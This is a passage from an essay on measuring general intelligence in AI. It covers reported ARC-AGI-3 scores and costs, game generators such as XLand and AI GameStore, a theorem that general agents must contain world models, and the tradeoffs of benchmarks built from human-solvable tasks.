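The first models made mistakes that a child might avoid. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade classic Breakout. Knowledge of human culture helps with most tasks, but it was a handicap in this one.

The table shows how quickly scores rose. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the provider's setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The figures come from The Decoder, Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

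| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The 100% score for people means that human players have solved every environment, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

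By this measure the model learned from less experience than people did, but each run of GPT-6 Astra in the provider's setup cost between $17,000 and $24,000. Human participants received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Achille and Soatto want to measure success per unit of time or computation, so they might rank the model and the people differently.

The gap between the columns raises the question of what the test measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure, and the same model scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that all customers can use, but rules out software designed for the benchmark. This distinction seems reasonable, since a person who had to forget every thought after each move would also play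 badly.

Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as meaningful progress but doesn't call the model generally intelligent. Unlike most of what people deal with in life, ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness.

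Some of the earlier improvement may also have come from preparation. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that its training may have included similar puzzles. The model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are what we would expect from Chollet's argument about buying skill, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test. Keeping the individual tasks secret doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones.

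### Games from a generator

Games can also come from a generator, which makes the set of problems too large to memorise. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber propose adapting the Legg-Hutter score to finite time and sampling games from a suitably biased description language. In a general-purpose language such as BF, describing a wall that stops a moving object takes many instructions. A language for games can have a single word for such a wall, so a short random description is much more likely to produce a game that a person could play.

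The result is still an n-bit test, but with a reference machine that resembles part of the human world. This introduces some bias, since whoever chooses the vocabulary decides which kinds of games are simple.

DeepMind built a much larger generator in 2021. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, which produces three-dimensional worlds with movable objects, other players and a goal for each player. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding one object or standing near another, so a small set of conditions yields an enormous number of games. The final generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million tasks, from some 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

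The researchers then tested the agents on games held out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve. This is a low bar, but it covers the agents' weakest results, which an average can hide. The researchers also compared agents by percentiles of their scores across tasks, because the maximum reward varied by task.

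XLand's agents were tested in the same kind of world they had trained in, with the same physics and the same types of goal. Their success showed that they could handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it was little evidence of how well they would do in a game with different physics, let alone a card game.

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025), Lance Ying and colleagues argue that people adapt quickly because they can build a model of an unfamiliar environment from a little experience. They call for sets of new games whose underlying structure keeps changing, so that developers can't prepare for it and a system has to learn while it plays.

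Their next paper, *AI GameStore* (2026), takes as its ideal test set every game that people could design for other people to enjoy. This set has no obvious limit, and human taste filters it, since people tend not to play games they find impossible or pointless. To sample from it, Ying and colleagues had language models adapt popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, with people helping to refine the results. They produced 100 games and tested seven models in short sessions. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. Those models came out before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the figure is a poor guide to how current models would do.

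A sample based on popularity measures how a system would do on games like those that many people play today, but it also reflects what is in fashion in the app stores. The ideal set includes games that nobody has thought of, which a method that starts from existing titles will rarely reach.

### Every goal up to depth n

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general agent by its success at every goal up to a certain size in one environment, without using a universal language. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability.

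The simplest goals are to reach one of a chosen set of states, or to take a particular action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is its number of steps. They can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

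An agent counts as general up to depth n, with a failure rate of δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

its chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance.

If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Impossible goals don't count against the agent, because even the best possible robot would have no chance of achieving them.

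This has the same form as the n-bit definition. A fixed language describes the goals, a number limits their size, and the agent must handle all of them. But the language can refer only to the environment's own states and actions. A world with two states and two actions has four state-action pairs, and so 16 sets of pairs. With three choices of timing, that gives 48 single goals and 48² = 2,304 sequences of two, including some that are trivial or impossible and not counting goals with alternatives. The list quickly becomes enormous as depth increases, but it never includes a goal about anything outside that world.

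The definition also needs no weights, unlike the Legg-Hutter score, which takes its weights from its reference machine. A system has to meet the same standard on every goal, so no choice of weights can hide a specialist's failures.

Richens and colleagues prove that any such agent must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp 70% of the time. In a simplified version of the proof, the examiner asks the agent to choose between two goals for 100 pulls: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches reveals the probability, even if the agent has no explicit record of it.

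For a transition with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 10 percentage points at a depth of 101 and at most one point at a depth of 10,001. So an agent that often fails at very long goals must still know its environment well. Its knowledge of rare events may be inaccurate, because the error can be large compared with a small P. The theorem gives no useful limit for a depth of one, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

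So if researchers can't recover an accurate model of the environment from an agent's choices, the agent isn't general in this sense. No comparable result holds for an agent with a middling Legg-Hutter score, since it may do well everywhere except in the environments it doesn't understand.

But depth is an even worse guide to difficulty than description length. Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. In a finite world like this, an agent that acts at random will eventually reach any given state. If the world contains a computer, "eventually display a factor of this number" is a goal of depth one, and random typing will achieve it. As with universal search, brute force is enough when there is no time limit. The hard goals are those that require a particular result at the next step, because the agent can't try again.

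The larger limitation is that someone has to choose the environment. An agent can satisfy the definition perfectly in a world with two states and know nothing else. For the definition to cover general intelligence in the ordinary sense, the environment would have to be close to the real world, which nobody can write down as a list of states.

### What human problems gain and lose

The clearest advantage of using problems from the human world is that AI systems can be compared with people. ARC Prize could test hundreds of people in 90-minute sessions, whereas Legg and Veness's AIQ test is far too long for anyone to take. Designers can also use human results to find faults in the tasks. If nobody can solve a game, its designers may have made a mistake, but a random program that nobody can solve may just be hard.

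It is harder to show that the tasks are relevant to what people do. People don't need to move coloured blocks in a game without instructions, and ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world. Core Knowledge makes the tasks understandable to people, but not useful. The games in *AI GameStore* are closer to what people choose to do, but success at them still doesn't show that a system could do a job such as running a shop.

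The loss of independence affects what a score means. A score on randomly chosen n-bit problems estimates the score on all n-bit problems. Designers made the ARC-AGI-3 games by hand, so a score of 100% on them doesn't estimate the score on any larger set that one could define. The choice of tasks is also biased. The series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and general intelligence, so its designers look for things that people can do and current machines can't. A score below 1% on a new version therefore shows that such tasks exist, but not what share of human abilities they represent.

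When machines catch up with humans on one version of ARC-AGI, the designers look for tasks that humans still do better. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas. New versions keep the series useful to researchers, but scores on different versions aren't on the same scale. With an n-bit test, an examiner can raise n and keep the same language for describing problems, although more bits don't guarantee harder problems.

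Tests that people must be able to solve also reveal little about abilities beyond human ones. Two systems that both score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 may differ greatly, and counting their actions separates them only on games that are easy for both. C-test ONE avoids this limit because the examiner has the rule even when no test-taker finds it. Games could work similarly if the designers kept a solution that no player had found. But the designers would then have to drop the requirement that people can solve every environment, and they would lose the evidence that the hardest games are fair.
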